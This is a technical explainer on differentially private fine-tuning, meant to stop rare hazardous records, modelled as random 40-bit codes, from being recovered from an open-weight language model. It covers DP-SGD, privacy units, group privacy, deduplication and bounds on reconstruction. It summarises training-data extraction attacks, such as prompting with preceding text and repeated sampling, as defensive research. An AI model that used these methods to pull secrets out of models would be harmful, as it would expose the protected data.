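# Differentially private fine-tuning on rare hazardous records and its cost to rare capabilities

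## Hazardous records, fine-tuning and differential privacy

Differentially private fine-tuning adapts a language model to a specialised collection of documents while limiting how much any one document can change the resulting model. It is usually used to protect personal information, such as a patient's details in medical notes. It may also be useful when a few documents contain technical details that could help someone cause serious harm, because a model that barely depends on any single document reveals little of what only that document contains. For the same reason, the model may fail to learn harmless and valuable information found in only a few documents.

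### The running case

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a language model on 100,000 internal documents. The model is open, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each document is one record, the basic unit of training data. A few are hazardous records, each of which contains one dangerous parameter. A random 40-bit code, a string of forty zeros and ones chosen by coin flips, stands in for each parameter, and each code appears in only one document. There are about 1.1 trillion possible codes, so someone who has never seen the document has about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of guessing its code on the first try.

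Privacy researchers use a similar device called a canary, an invented secret that they plant in the training data and then try to extract from the finished model. A random code is harmless, and the chance of guessing it can be calculated exactly. But it is an imperfect substitute for a real parameter, which someone may be able to partly deduce from textbook knowledge. According to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), how the secret is embedded in the surrounding text greatly affects the risk of memorisation, and it remains uncertain how well recovering canaries predicts the vulnerability of other records.

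The laboratory wants a model that is competent in its field and from which nobody can recover a code. Most of that competence is easy to preserve, because thousands of documents teach the field's vocabulary and standard methods. Rare capabilities, which a model has only because of a few records in its training data, are harder to preserve. For example, a hazardous document that contains a code might also be the only place where the laboratory describes a harmless calibration routine. The staff would like the model to learn the routine without the code, but differentially private training does not separate the two, because it limits the influence of the document as a whole.

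### Memorisation and recovery

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developer first trains it on a very large general corpus, and fine-tuning continues that training on a smaller, specialised one. For each document, the training program computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text, and the gradient, the direction in which to move the weights so that the loss falls. It then moves the weights slightly in that direction. Many such steps build general skill in the subject, but they can also make the model unusually good at predicting the exact wording of particular documents, which is called memorisation. Recovery is the further step of extracting details of those documents from the trained model, word for word or in substance.

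Secrets that appear more often in the fine-tuning data are much easier to recover. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) mixed 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing one to fifty times, into the fine-tuning data of four models with roughly one to two billion weights each. They then gave the model the text that had preceded a secret and checked whether the reply contained the secret. After ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA-3.2-1B, they recovered 16% of the secrets that had appeared five times, 64% at ten appearances and 95% at twenty. They recovered far fewer from Gemma-3-1B, with 8% at twenty appearances and 62% at fifty.

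When the team put the same fifty secrets into Gemma-2-2B at different frequencies, they recovered none when each secret appeared once and 98% when each appeared fifty times. This is weak evidence that ordinary fine-tuning is safe for a laboratory whose codes each occur in one document, because the attacks took only the model's single most likely answer or ten random samples per secret. Someone who has downloaded the weights can try far more. Choosing a lighter form of fine-tuning does not help much either. The popular technique LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, did not prevent memorisation in the tests of *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026), which ran for twenty passes over the data. Noor and colleagues also used LoRA.

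### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy replaces the question of which attacks have failed so far with a limit that holds for every attack. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, state the definition in its standard form. Take two training sets D and D′ that are identical except that one record is present in the first and absent from the second. A randomised training algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible outcomes,

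Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality requires the trained model to behave almost as if the record had never been there. It covers every set of outcomes, so the laboratory can choose S to be the set of all models that print the code in reply to a particular prompt. Training without the document produces such a model only by chance. Training with the document produces one with at most e^ε times that probability, plus δ.

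Epsilon (ε) sets the factor by which the record may change a probability. At epsilon 1 the factor is 2.7, at epsilon 4.4 it is about 81, and at epsilon 10 it is about 22,000. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this factor. Abadi and colleagues prefer a delta below one divided by the number of records, and an example shows why. An algorithm that published each document in full with probability δ, and did nothing else, would satisfy the definition with epsilon 0. With a delta of 0.00001 and 100,000 documents, it would publish one document on average. That delta is common in the literature, but it equals the limit for the laboratory, which is a reason to choose a lower one.

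Differential privacy is a guarantee about the training algorithm. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) points out that it is not a property of the dataset, and that a deterministic algorithm cannot provide it except in trivial cases. Nobody can therefore establish differential privacy by inspecting one finished model; they need to know how the laboratory trained it.

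Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows the full training procedure, holds the model's weights and even controls all the other records. This suits an open model, whose weights the laboratory cannot recall after release. Neither prompting nor further training on material independent of the protected record can weaken the privacy guarantee.

### One step of DP-SGD

The standard algorithm for training a neural network under this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It changes ordinary training by capping each record's contribution and adding random noise. In the version of Abadi and colleagues, one step runs as follows.

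1. The program includes each record in the current batch independently with probability q. With 100,000 documents and q = 0.01, a batch holds about 1,000 documents.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for each document in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C by dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. Short gradients stay as they are, and long ones shrink to length C.
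4. It adds the clipped gradients together, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number sigma (σ) is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size and moves the weights against the result, by an amount that the learning rate sets.

The noise obscures rare lessons more than common ones. Suppose sigma is 4 and 200 documents in a batch teach the same thing, with clipped gradients of length C that all point the same way. Together they push the weights by 200C, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 4C. A lone hazardous document pushes by at most C against the same noise, which hides the code and the harmless calibration routine in that document equally well.

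Over many steps a lone document gains some ground, because its pushes can add up in one direction while the random noise partly cancels. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the rough relation

ε ≈ q × √(T × log(1/δ)) / σ,

where q is the sampling probability, T the number of training steps, log the natural logarithm, and σ the noise multiplier. Doubling the noise halves epsilon, and quadrupling the number of steps doubles it. The clipping length C does not appear, since the noise scales with it.

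The relation is useful for predicting the direction of a change, but it cannot certify a training run. Abadi and colleagues worked through an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.00001, in which each document is used about 100 times. The rough relation gives an epsilon of 0.85, while their accounting method, which tracks the privacy loss step by step, gave about 1.26. An older general-purpose theorem gave 9.34 for the same run. In practice, the laboratory would use a numerical accountant, a program that computes the total privacy loss from the actual settings.

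Noor and colleagues repeated their experiment with clipping but no noise. This delayed recovery in some models, but they still extracted every secret from LLaMA-3.2-1B when the secrets appeared fifty times. When they added noise, at epsilon 5 and delta 0.00001, they recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts across the four models. Training with both clipping and noise also greatly reduced accuracy on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives about 33%. LLaMA's accuracy was 47%, compared with 79% after ordinary fine-tuning, and Gemma-2's was 74%, compared with 87%. The models were taught this skill with 20,000 training examples, so these results do not measure the loss of a rare capability.

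### A more convenient scale: mu

Epsilon values are hard to compare because each depends on the delta that accompanies it. For the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normally distributed noise to a result, an epsilon of 8 at a delta of one in a billion is a stronger guarantee than an epsilon of 6 at a delta of one in 100,000. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and recommends a different scale, Gaussian differential privacy, which has a single parameter, mu (μ).

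Mu limits how well an attacker who sees the trained model can decide whether a given record was in the training data. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, explain that this decision is at least as hard as telling whether one random number came from a standard normal distribution or from the same distribution shifted by mu. At mu = 0 the two distributions are identical and the attacker can only guess, while at mu = 3 they barely overlap.

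For the Gaussian mechanism, mu is the most that one record can change the result divided by the standard deviation of the noise, as *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) also states. In a DP-SGD step that is certain to include the hazardous document, the document can change the sum by up to C and the noise has a standard deviation of σC, so mu is 1/σ, or 0.25 when σ is 4. Random sampling greatly reduces the privacy loss of each step. Over the 10,000-step run above, the document's contributions add up to at most about 100C, and the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 4C × √10,000 = 400C. The ratio is again 0.25, which is roughly the mu of the entire run, though the certified figure has to be computed with a privacy accountant.

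To translate mu into epsilon, Kulynych and Honkela use the exact formula

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε × Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Solving it for epsilon at a delta of 0.00001 gives the second column below. The third column follows from the definition of mu. It shows the largest share of training records that any attacker could correctly identify as such while wrongly accusing 1% of the records that were not in the training data.

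| mu | epsilon at delta = 0.00001 | highest detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 10.0 | 37% |
| 3 | 16.7 | 75% |

If the laboratory prefers a delta of one in a million, the same guarantee of mu = 1 is written as epsilon 4.9. Dong, Roth and Su, who introduced the mu scale in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), considered a mu of 0.5 or less to be reasonable privacy and thought that a mu of 6 or more gave almost no guarantee of privacy.

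A single pair of epsilon and delta also makes DP-SGD's privacy protection look weaker than it is. Gomez and colleagues examined an image-classification run with epsilon 8 at delta 0.00001. That pair alone guarantees only that an attacker who accepts 10% false alarms detects at most 99.95% of the training records. The full analysis lowers the limit to 61%, and the corresponding mu of 1.57 summarizes that analysis almost perfectly. Their rule of thumb is that mu describes DP-SGD very closely when sigma is at least 2 and training lasts at least 400 steps. Mu does not suit every private algorithm, and some have no finite mu.

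### Hiding a record, preventing recovery and excluding a subject

People who propose differential privacy for dangerous material may have any of three aims in mind, and the guarantee serves them unequally.

The definition directly addresses whether an outsider can tell that a record was used. An attempt to find this out is called a membership inference attack, and mu measures the best possible success of such attacks. This can be a hospital's main concern, since a patient's presence in a dataset may reveal a diagnosis. The laboratory has little reason to care if an outsider works out that a certain report was in the corpus, so long as the code in the report stays hidden.

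A limit on detecting whether a document was in the training data also limits recovery of the code, because anyone who could reliably extract the code from the model could also tell that the document had been there. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a bound that depends on how easily an attacker could have guessed the detail without the model, which is why the forty bits matter.

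Preventing recovery of the code does not guarantee that membership stays hidden, because membership is only one bit of information and the code is forty. Hayes and colleagues attacked image classifiers with knowledge of every other training record and every noisy gradient, but their best attack began to reconstruct handwritten digits well only at an epsilon somewhere between 100 and 1,000. A laboratory that cares only about recovery may therefore be able to use a larger epsilon, and less noise, than a hospital that must also hide membership.

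A membership test may not show whether a secret can be extracted. In a broader audit by Noor and colleagues, a membership score separated training secrets from unseen ones almost perfectly in several models trained without privacy protection. In their matched experiments, the same kind of score was little better than chance at predicting which secrets they could extract. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, deliberately built a model that passed the usual membership audits but still produced a secret verbatim in response to one special prompt.

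Differential privacy is not designed to keep a subject out of a model altogether. Dwork (2011), one of the concept's inventors, explained this limit with a parable in which a study finds that smoking causes cancer and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, go up. They go up whether or not Mary's data were in the study, so differential privacy does not protect her from this harm. Similarly, if a dangerous parameter follows from principles that thousands of the laboratory's documents explain, a privately fine-tuned model may still learn enough to work it out. Private fine-tuning also does not remove a parameter that the open model already picked up during its original training.

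Brown and colleagues made a related objection in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022). They argued that differential privacy protects a person only as far as withholding that person's data would, whereas information in text often spans several people's data. One of the laboratory's codes would lose protection in the same way if it appeared in a report, an email about the report and a spreadsheet. Withholding any one of these files would leave the code in the other two, so a guarantee that counts each file as a separate record would protect the code less.

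## Preparing the corpus and defining recovery

Before training, the laboratory has to choose the privacy unit, which is what counts as one item of data under the guarantee. If the code appears in several files, how much protection it loses depends on this choice. The laboratory also has to decide what counts as recovering a code and estimate how easily someone could guess the code without the model.

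### Choosing the privacy unit

We have assumed so far that each code in the running case appears in only one document. Suppose a search of the corpus finds one of the codes in three documents: a protocol, an earlier draft of it and an email about it. Asha wrote the protocol and the draft, and Ben sent her the email. The code appears twice in the protocol, several pages apart.

Training software often works with fixed-length sequences instead of documents. Google's one-billion-parameter model *VaultGemma* (2025), trained with differential privacy from the start, used sequences of 1,024 tokens. The software packed short documents together and split long ones to fill these sequences. The privacy guarantee applies to one sequence, so a long document can span several privacy units.

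For an organisation, the natural unit may be a person. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of emails to show how much the protection depends on the rule that links data to people. If each email is linked only to its sender, a person's secret remains exposed when it also appears in messages they received. Linking each email to every recipient as well extends the guarantee to the text of all messages that involve one person, but not to the pattern of who wrote to whom.

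For the laboratory's code, the options compare as follows if training gives each unit a mu of 1.

| Privacy unit | Units that contain the code | mu for the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024-token sequence | 4: two from the protocol, one from the draft, one from the email | 4 |
| Document | 3 | 3 |
| Cluster of near-copies | 1, or 2 if the clustering misses the email | 1 or 2 |
| Contributor, counting authors only | 2: Asha and Ben | 2 |
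| Contributor, counting authors and recipients | 1: Asha has a link to all three | 1 |

The cluster suits the laboratory best because it covers every record that contains the same dangerous detail. A contributor unit would limit the influence of everything Asha has written, most of it harmless, and would still fail if two people who never corresponded had each recorded the same code. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of private document retrieval, points out that nobody can interpret an epsilon without knowing which unit it protects.

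### Group privacy

The last column of the table follows from group privacy, the weaker guarantee that holds when the same content appears in several units. If the content appears in k units, mu is multiplied by k.

In the 10,000-step run described earlier, one document's total push of 100C against noise of 400C gave a mu of roughly 0.25. Three documents with the same code can together push by 300C against the same noise, which gives a mu of 0.75.

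Applying the one-copy limit repeatedly, as Che and colleagues do, gives the same rule. With a mu of 1 and 1% false alarms, the chance of detecting one copy is at most 9.2%. Using 9.2% as the false-alarm rate in the same formula gives a limit of 37% for two copies, and using 37% gives 75% for three. These match the earlier limits for a mu of 2 and 3.

Epsilon and delta deteriorate less transparently. If one document has a guarantee of (ε, δ), the conversion in *From One Query to Many* gives k documents

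(kε, δ × (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε))).

A guarantee with an epsilon of 4.4 and a delta of 0.00001, equivalent to a mu of 1, converts to an epsilon of 13.2 and a delta of 0.067 for three copies. That delta allows a 6.7% chance of an outcome that the epsilon does not limit. The conversion also overstates epsilon, since three copies have a mu of 3, which corresponds to an epsilon of only about 8.2 at the same delta.

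VaultGemma's guarantee is an epsilon of 2 at a delta of about one in nine billion, but its developers sampled some documents up to seven times and counted repeated sequences as separate units. For a document that appeared in seven sequences, the same conversion gives an epsilon of 14 at a delta of one in 50,000.

A laboratory using DP-SGD can avoid the general conversion by computing the group guarantee directly, as Ganesh (2024) does in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*. At each step, each of the k copies enters the batch with probability q, so the number present follows a binomial distribution. In the worst case, the gradients of the j copies in the batch all point in the same direction and shift the sum by jC. A privacy accountant then adds up the privacy loss from this mixture over the whole run. The older approach needs the one-record guarantee at an extremely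 small delta, which software cannot always compute. In one example with 2,000 steps, a sampling probability of 0.01 and a noise multiplier of 1, a widely used library reported an infinite epsilon for groups of nine or more.

For pure differential privacy, where delta is zero, Che and colleagues found the exact effect of copies on memorisation. They measure memorisation with any score between 0 and 1 that a tester could compute from the model, such as the probability it assigns to the code. The memorisation advantage is how much the average score rises when the training data contain the copies instead of ordinary records. At epsilon 1, the advantage from one copy is at most 0.462. For two copies, the naive rule of treating them as one record with an epsilon of 2 gives a bound of 0.762, but the true maximum is 0.632.

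The naive rule is too pessimistic because it skips the dataset with one copy, where the guarantee must also hold. At ε = 1, each added copy can multiply a low average score by at most e, about 2.72. Once the score is high, each copy can divide its distance from 1 by at most e. So a score that averages 0.10 without the code can rise to 0.27 with one copy and 0.73 with two, a gain of 0.63. For k copies, the maximum gain is 1 − e^(−kε/2) if k is even and 1 − 2e^(−(k−1)ε/2)/(e^ε + 1) if k is odd. Three copies at ε = 1 allow a gain of 0.80, while the naive rule gives 0.91.

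This refinement does not help the laboratory much, because DP-SGD's Gaussian noise never gives a delta of zero, and k times mu is already exact for the Gaussian mechanism. When mu is 1, the largest possible advantage is 0.38 for one copy, 0.68 for two and 0.87 for three. But when Che and colleagues privately fine-tuned a small language model with up to eight copies of each canary, the average score never moved by more than 0.006.

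### Finding and limiting copies

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, is the easiest way to keep k small. Exact methods typically delete any run of 50 or more tokens that also occurs elsewhere. Other methods estimate the overlap between whole documents or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

Exact methods miss duplicates with small edits. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten versions of a 100-token sequence into each of 100 public-domain books and fine-tuned a model on the books. On a membership test where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.90 with ten exact copies, 0.59 with a single copy, and 0.87 with ten versions that differed from the original by four tokens. Four evenly spaced changes were enough to get the versions past a filter for repeated runs of 50 tokens.

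In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), the same team later estimated that a near-copy with 10% of its tokens replaced has 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy's effect, and one with half replaced has 0.13 to 0.19. In a large public corpus whose makers had already removed duplicate documents, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near-copies that differed from it by no more than about 10%. For group privacy, each near-copy counts as a full copy whatever its measured effect, because its clipped gradient can be as large as any other.

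Ordinary office work produces such near-copies. *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) gives the example of colleagues who separately ask a chatbot to improve an email, slides and talking points about the same confidential project. Each text would pass current deduplication filters.

Shilov and colleagues found that models memorise paraphrases mainly through the tokens they share with the original, and that preserving the meaning adds little. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) tested whether generated Python programs behave like programs in the training data. Near-copies in meaning predicted this functional leakage, while near-copies in wording predicted textual leakage. The two results are compatible because Shilov and colleagues tested whether models recognise a particular wording, and the code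 study tested what the output does. A laboratory worried about leaking a usable method should therefore cluster records by meaning as well as by wording.

The laboratory knows its codes, so it can first search for them and put all documents that contain the same code in one cluster. It can then add documents with similar text or embeddings and check the file history for drafts. A string search would miss a real parameter that one document gives in Celsius and another in kelvin, as well as any hazard that nobody has identified. A loose similarity threshold catches more copies, but it may group thousands of ordinary documents on one topic into a single unit. Together, those documents would then have no more influence than one document, and the model would learn less of the field's common knowledge.

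After forming the clusters, the laboratory must limit what each one contributes. It could keep at most b documents from each cluster and account for b copies. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes this approach for data from individual users. Keeping only the protocol would reduce k to 1 but lose the harmless calibration routine if only the draft describes it.

Alternatively, the training program could average the gradients of a cluster's documents and clip the average as if it were one record's gradient. All three documents would then contribute, and their combined contribution would still have norm at most C. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares this approach, applied to users, with the simpler method of training on individual records and using group privacy to convert the record-level guarantee into a user-level one.

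Averaging works only if each document belongs to one unit. For emails with several recipients, Ganesh and colleagues instead select a subset in which nobody has more than a fixed number of messages. Finding the largest such subset is intractable in general, so they use a greedy procedure, which tends to keep messages that involve few people. If clusters share documents, capping the number of documents per cluster would similarly tend to exclude documents that mention several hazardous details.

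The laboratory should count copies in the final training data, because sampling its best documents several times after removing duplicates, as VaultGemma's developers did, reintroduces copies.

### What counts as recovery

Differential privacy covers every set of outcomes, so the laboratory can define recovery in whatever way matches the harm. However, a broader definition raises the baseline guess probability, which is the chance of recovery if the record had not been in the training data.

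The usual tests check for verbatim text. VaultGemma's developers gave the model 50 tokens from a training document and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They called a perfect match exact memorisation and a match with up to 10% edits approximate memorisation. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation, also uses a 50-token prompt but checks the next 100 tokens. Neither test suits the laboratory's codes. A continuation could pass the approximate test even if its only errors were in the code, and a model that gave the right code in a new sentence would fail both tests.

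The laboratory is concerned with the key value. Kulynych and colleagues define attribute inference as correctly guessing one property of an otherwise unknown record, and reconstruction as making a guess whose error falls below a chosen tolerance. The laboratory might count any temperature within five degrees as recovered, but a code is useful only if it matches exactly.

A usable paraphrase is the hardest kind of recovery to measure. According to *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026), how much text a model has memorised verbatim does not necessarily predict whether plain questions can draw out the information. Suppressing exact copies can also increase paraphrases. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) altered a model's internal activity to discourage memorised text, which cut exact reproduction from 54% to 25% of outputs, but the share of outputs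 that were similar in meaning without being exact rose from 31% to 36%. The similarity score used here cannot distinguish leaked information from an innocent resemblance, so a test for paraphrases needs someone to judge whether the answer contains the dangerous detail.

The laboratory must also decide how many guesses to allow. Che and colleagues let the attacker send any number of prompts and then submit a list of m candidates, and they count the attack as successful if the secret is on the list. The right m is the number of candidates that someone could realistically test. A single guess is too strict if a person can check candidates easily. Noor and colleagues also note that repeated sampling can recover text that is missing from a model's most likely answer.

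The bound of Che and colleagues, like the privacy guarantee itself, holds even if the attacker has the weights. It covers someone who observed training only if the guarantee extends to the intermediate models. Standard DP-SGD accounting covers those models, but not any unprotected gradients that the laboratory saves during training.

### Estimating the baseline guess probability

The baseline is the total probability of the m most likely candidates, given everything the attacker knows apart from the influence of the protected record. Min-entropy expresses the probability of the single most likely candidate in bits:

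H = −log₂(probability of the most likely candidate), and baseline ≤ m × 2^(−H).

A random 40-bit code has 40 bits of min-entropy, so a list of 1,000 guesses has about a one in 1.1 billion chance of containing it.

A temperature that is equally likely to be any of twenty round values has a min-entropy of 4.3 bits. One guess succeeds 5% of the time, and five guesses succeed 25% of the time. If the values are five degrees apart and an answer within five degrees counts, one guess can cover three values and succeed 15% of the time. If textbooks make one value 30% likely, the min-entropy falls to 1.7 bits. Adding noise in training cannot reduce the attacker's success below these rates.

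When some values are much more likely than others, the formula can overstate the baseline for a list. Che and colleagues give an example with 2.5 bits of min-entropy, where the formula gives four guesses a success rate of up to 71%, but the four most likely values have a total probability of only 36%. The laboratory should add up the actual probabilities where it can.

Text elsewhere in the corpus raises the baseline if it reveals any of the code, because the guarantee assumes that an attacker may know all the other records. If an unrelated report reveals the first eight bits of the code, 32 remain, and each guess becomes 256 times as likely to succeed. If the email gives the whole code and lies outside the protected unit, the baseline is 1, and the guarantee for the protocol still holds but does not protect the code. The laboratory must therefore treat every copy as part of the group and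 count only partial clues towards the baseline.

Pretraining raises the baseline in the same way, since an attacker can ask the original open model for the parameter. The laboratory can use that model's own probabilities to estimate the effect:

1. It sets aside every document in the hazardous cluster.
2. It writes several prompts that an informed outsider might use, including the sentence that leads up to the parameter, and adds any relevant passages from the remaining corpus.
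3. For each candidate value, it multiplies the base model's probabilities for the successive tokens and adds up the different ways of writing the same value.
4. It adds up the probabilities of the m likeliest candidates and keeps the highest total from any prompt.

The laboratory can score all twenty possible temperatures. For longer secrets, Che and colleagues search the possible continuations in order of probability. Adding a token never makes a continuation more probable, so the search can stop once no unfinished continuation is more probable than the m-th most probable complete one. The search gave an exact answer for 80% to 87% of their canaries and an upper limit for the rest.

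Scoring only the true value can badly overstate the min-entropy. Suppose the model gives the true temperature a probability of one in 1,000 and the most likely temperature a probability of 30%. The true value scores about 10 bits, but the min-entropy is only 1.7 bits. In two experiments by Che and colleagues, this method wrongly placed 140 of 240 canaries in one and 58 of 120 in the other above the min-entropy needed for a sound extraction test.

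*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes an argument that hints in a prompt can make a model seem to have memorised more than it has. Giving the same prompts to the base model shows how much the hints alone reveal.

Even a careful estimate of the baseline may be too low, because a specialist can know more than the base model or combine clues that it misses. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is still hard to estimate when other documents are closely related to the secret. For a real parameter, the laboratory should also ask specialists who have not seen the hazardous documents for their best guesses, and use whichever estimate is higher. This step is unnecessary for a random code if the rest of the corpus contains no trace of it.

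### Worksheet for the running case

The next section uses these entries to set the privacy budget.

| Decision | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy unit | Cluster of documents that share a code or are near-copies | The protocol, draft and email all contain the code |
| Contribution limit | One clipped gradient per cluster | The three documents together can push by at most C |
| Number of copies, k | 1, with a second calculation for 2 | The search may have missed a copy |
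| Recovery | All 40 bits correct, in any wording or format | A partly correct code is useless |
| List of guesses, m | 1,000 | The laboratory assumes that an attacker could try this many |
| Access | Full weights | Anyone will be able to download the model |
| Clues elsewhere | None found | Each revealed bit would double the baseline |
| Min-entropy | 40 bits | Coin flips chose the code |
| Baseline guess probability | 1,000 ÷ 2^40, or about one in 1.1 billion | All codes are equally likely |

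## Setting the privacy budget from a limit on recovery

According to the laboratory's worksheet, an attacker with 1,000 guesses has about a one in 1.1 billion chance of naming a code without help from the hazardous documents. To turn this baseline into a privacy budget, the laboratory also needs a tolerated risk, the highest probability of recovery it will accept once the model is public. It can then use a bound on attack success to find the largest mu or epsilon that keeps the probability of recovery within that limit.

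### Early bounds and attacks

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, introduced the measure behind these bounds, reconstruction robustness. Their attacker holds the model's weights and knows the training algorithm and every training record except one. A probability distribution describes what the attacker already believes about the missing record. Training is reconstruction robust, for a chosen error tolerance and risk, if no such attacker can guess the record to within that tolerance with a probability above that risk. When delta is zero, the definition of differential privacy directly gives

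success ≤ baseline × e^ε.

At epsilon 8 the factor is about 3,000, so the laboratory's baseline of one in 1.1 billion could rise to at most 2.7 in a million.

Balle and colleagues also trained a neural network to reconstruct a training image from an image classifier's weights. The attack worked on ordinary classifiers but failed on private ones, even at values of epsilon far too large to hide membership.

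The stronger attack of Hayes and colleagues began to work on MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits mentioned earlier, at an epsilon between 100 and 1,000. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it began to work between 1,000 and 10,000.

The laboratory cannot adopt these thresholds, because they mark only where one attack failed, and that attack had to recover a whole picture with almost no prior knowledge. Hayes and colleagues then gave the attacker a list of ten pictures that included the target, so a blind guess would succeed 10% of the time. They trained for 100 steps and adjusted the noise to keep epsilon at 4 with a delta of 0.00001. When each step sampled 1% of the records, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time, and the theoretical limit was about 20%. When each step used nearly all the records, the figures were 32% and 35%. The same epsilon and delta can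 thus allow very different risks of recovery.

Hayes and colleagues derive their limit from the settings of DP-SGD instead of from epsilon. Some sets of training outcomes would be no more likely than the baseline if the record were absent. The limit is the highest probability that any of these sets could have with the record present. They estimated it by simulation, which suits a baseline of 10%, but at the laboratory's baseline only one simulated outcome in 1.1 billion would count towards the estimate.

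Stock, Shilov and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy*, made a similar case for language models. They privately fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on Wikipedia articles and one invented credit card number of 16 random digits. At the lowest noise they tried, a sigma of 0.3, their attack could not fully reconstruct the number even when it appeared up to 280 times as often as an ordinary record. Without privacy protection, the model gave the number a probability of 67%. For a 40-bit secret at a sigma of 0.4, their bound limited the leakage to part of the secret even after very long training, whereas the usual conversion from epsilon eventually gave no guarantee of protection.

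### The current bound

Kulynych and colleagues replaced these separate calculations with one formula that applies to any differentially private algorithm:

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline).

The function f describes the best possible membership test. For a given rate of false alarms, f is the lowest share of true members that any test could miss, so 1 − f is the highest share it could detect. The formula treats the baseline as a false-alarm rate. For a Gaussian guarantee it becomes

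success ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(baseline) + μ).

Φ is the same function as in the conversion from mu to epsilon. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. A 5% chance corresponds to −1.64, and a chance of one in 1.1 trillion to −7.05. The formula converts the baseline to a position, adds mu, and converts the result back into a probability.

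The proof has four steps:

1. Take one possible code and suppose that the laboratory trains without the hazardous document. The attack still names this code with some small probability a.
2. Now add the document with this code in it. Any attack that names the code also works as a membership test with false-alarm rate a, so the probability of naming the code is at most 1 − f(a).
3. Average over all the codes that the coin flips could have produced. A model trained without the document contains no information about which one they did produce, so the average of a cannot exceed the baseline.
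4. The curve 1 − f rises ever more slowly, so averaging first and then applying the curve gives at least as large a result as applying it first (Jensen's inequality). The average success is therefore at most 1 − f(baseline).

The result is an average over the random choice of code and the randomness of training.

*Ball Differential Privacy* (2026) follows the same steps for a weaker guarantee, which covers only swaps between records within a chosen distance of each other. Swapping similar records changes the result less, so the same limit on reconstruction requires less noise.

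Che and colleagues extended the bound to attackers who submit a list of guesses. They also constructed, for baselines arbitrarily close to any given value, a private algorithm and an attack whose success equals the bound, so the bound cannot be improved in general. In *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) report substantially lower limits than Kulynych and colleagues for an attack on a single record. However, their version of differential privacy compares datasets in which one record replaces another. The laboratory's guarantee, like the construction of Che and colleagues, is for adding or removing a record, so the laboratory should not count on the lower limits.

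The new bound lets a laboratory add less noise for the same calculated risk. Kulynych and colleagues compared it with an earlier method based on Rényi differential privacy, another way of tracking privacy loss, and found that it needed about 20% less noise. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of short texts and allowed training to raise the chance of recovery by at most 15 percentage points, whatever the baseline. With the same training method and only the amount of noise changed, the new calculation raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

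That target is much stricter than the laboratory needs. Keeping the increase below 15 points at every baseline requires a Gaussian guarantee with a mu of about 0.38. For a baseline of one in 1.1 billion and a tolerated risk of 1%, the Rényi method already allows a mu of 3.41. The new bound raises this to 3.68, which reduces the noise by only about 7%.

### The 40-bit code

Suppose the laboratory trains with a mu of 2 for each privacy unit. If its search missed some copies of a code, group privacy multiplies mu by the number of units that contain the code. The table shows the highest possible probability of recovery for an attacker who makes one guess and for one who makes 1,000, as in the worksheet.

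| Units that contain the code | mu for the code | One guess | 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 in 10 million | 3 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.12% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 6 | 15% | 49% |
| 4 | 8 | 83% | 98% |

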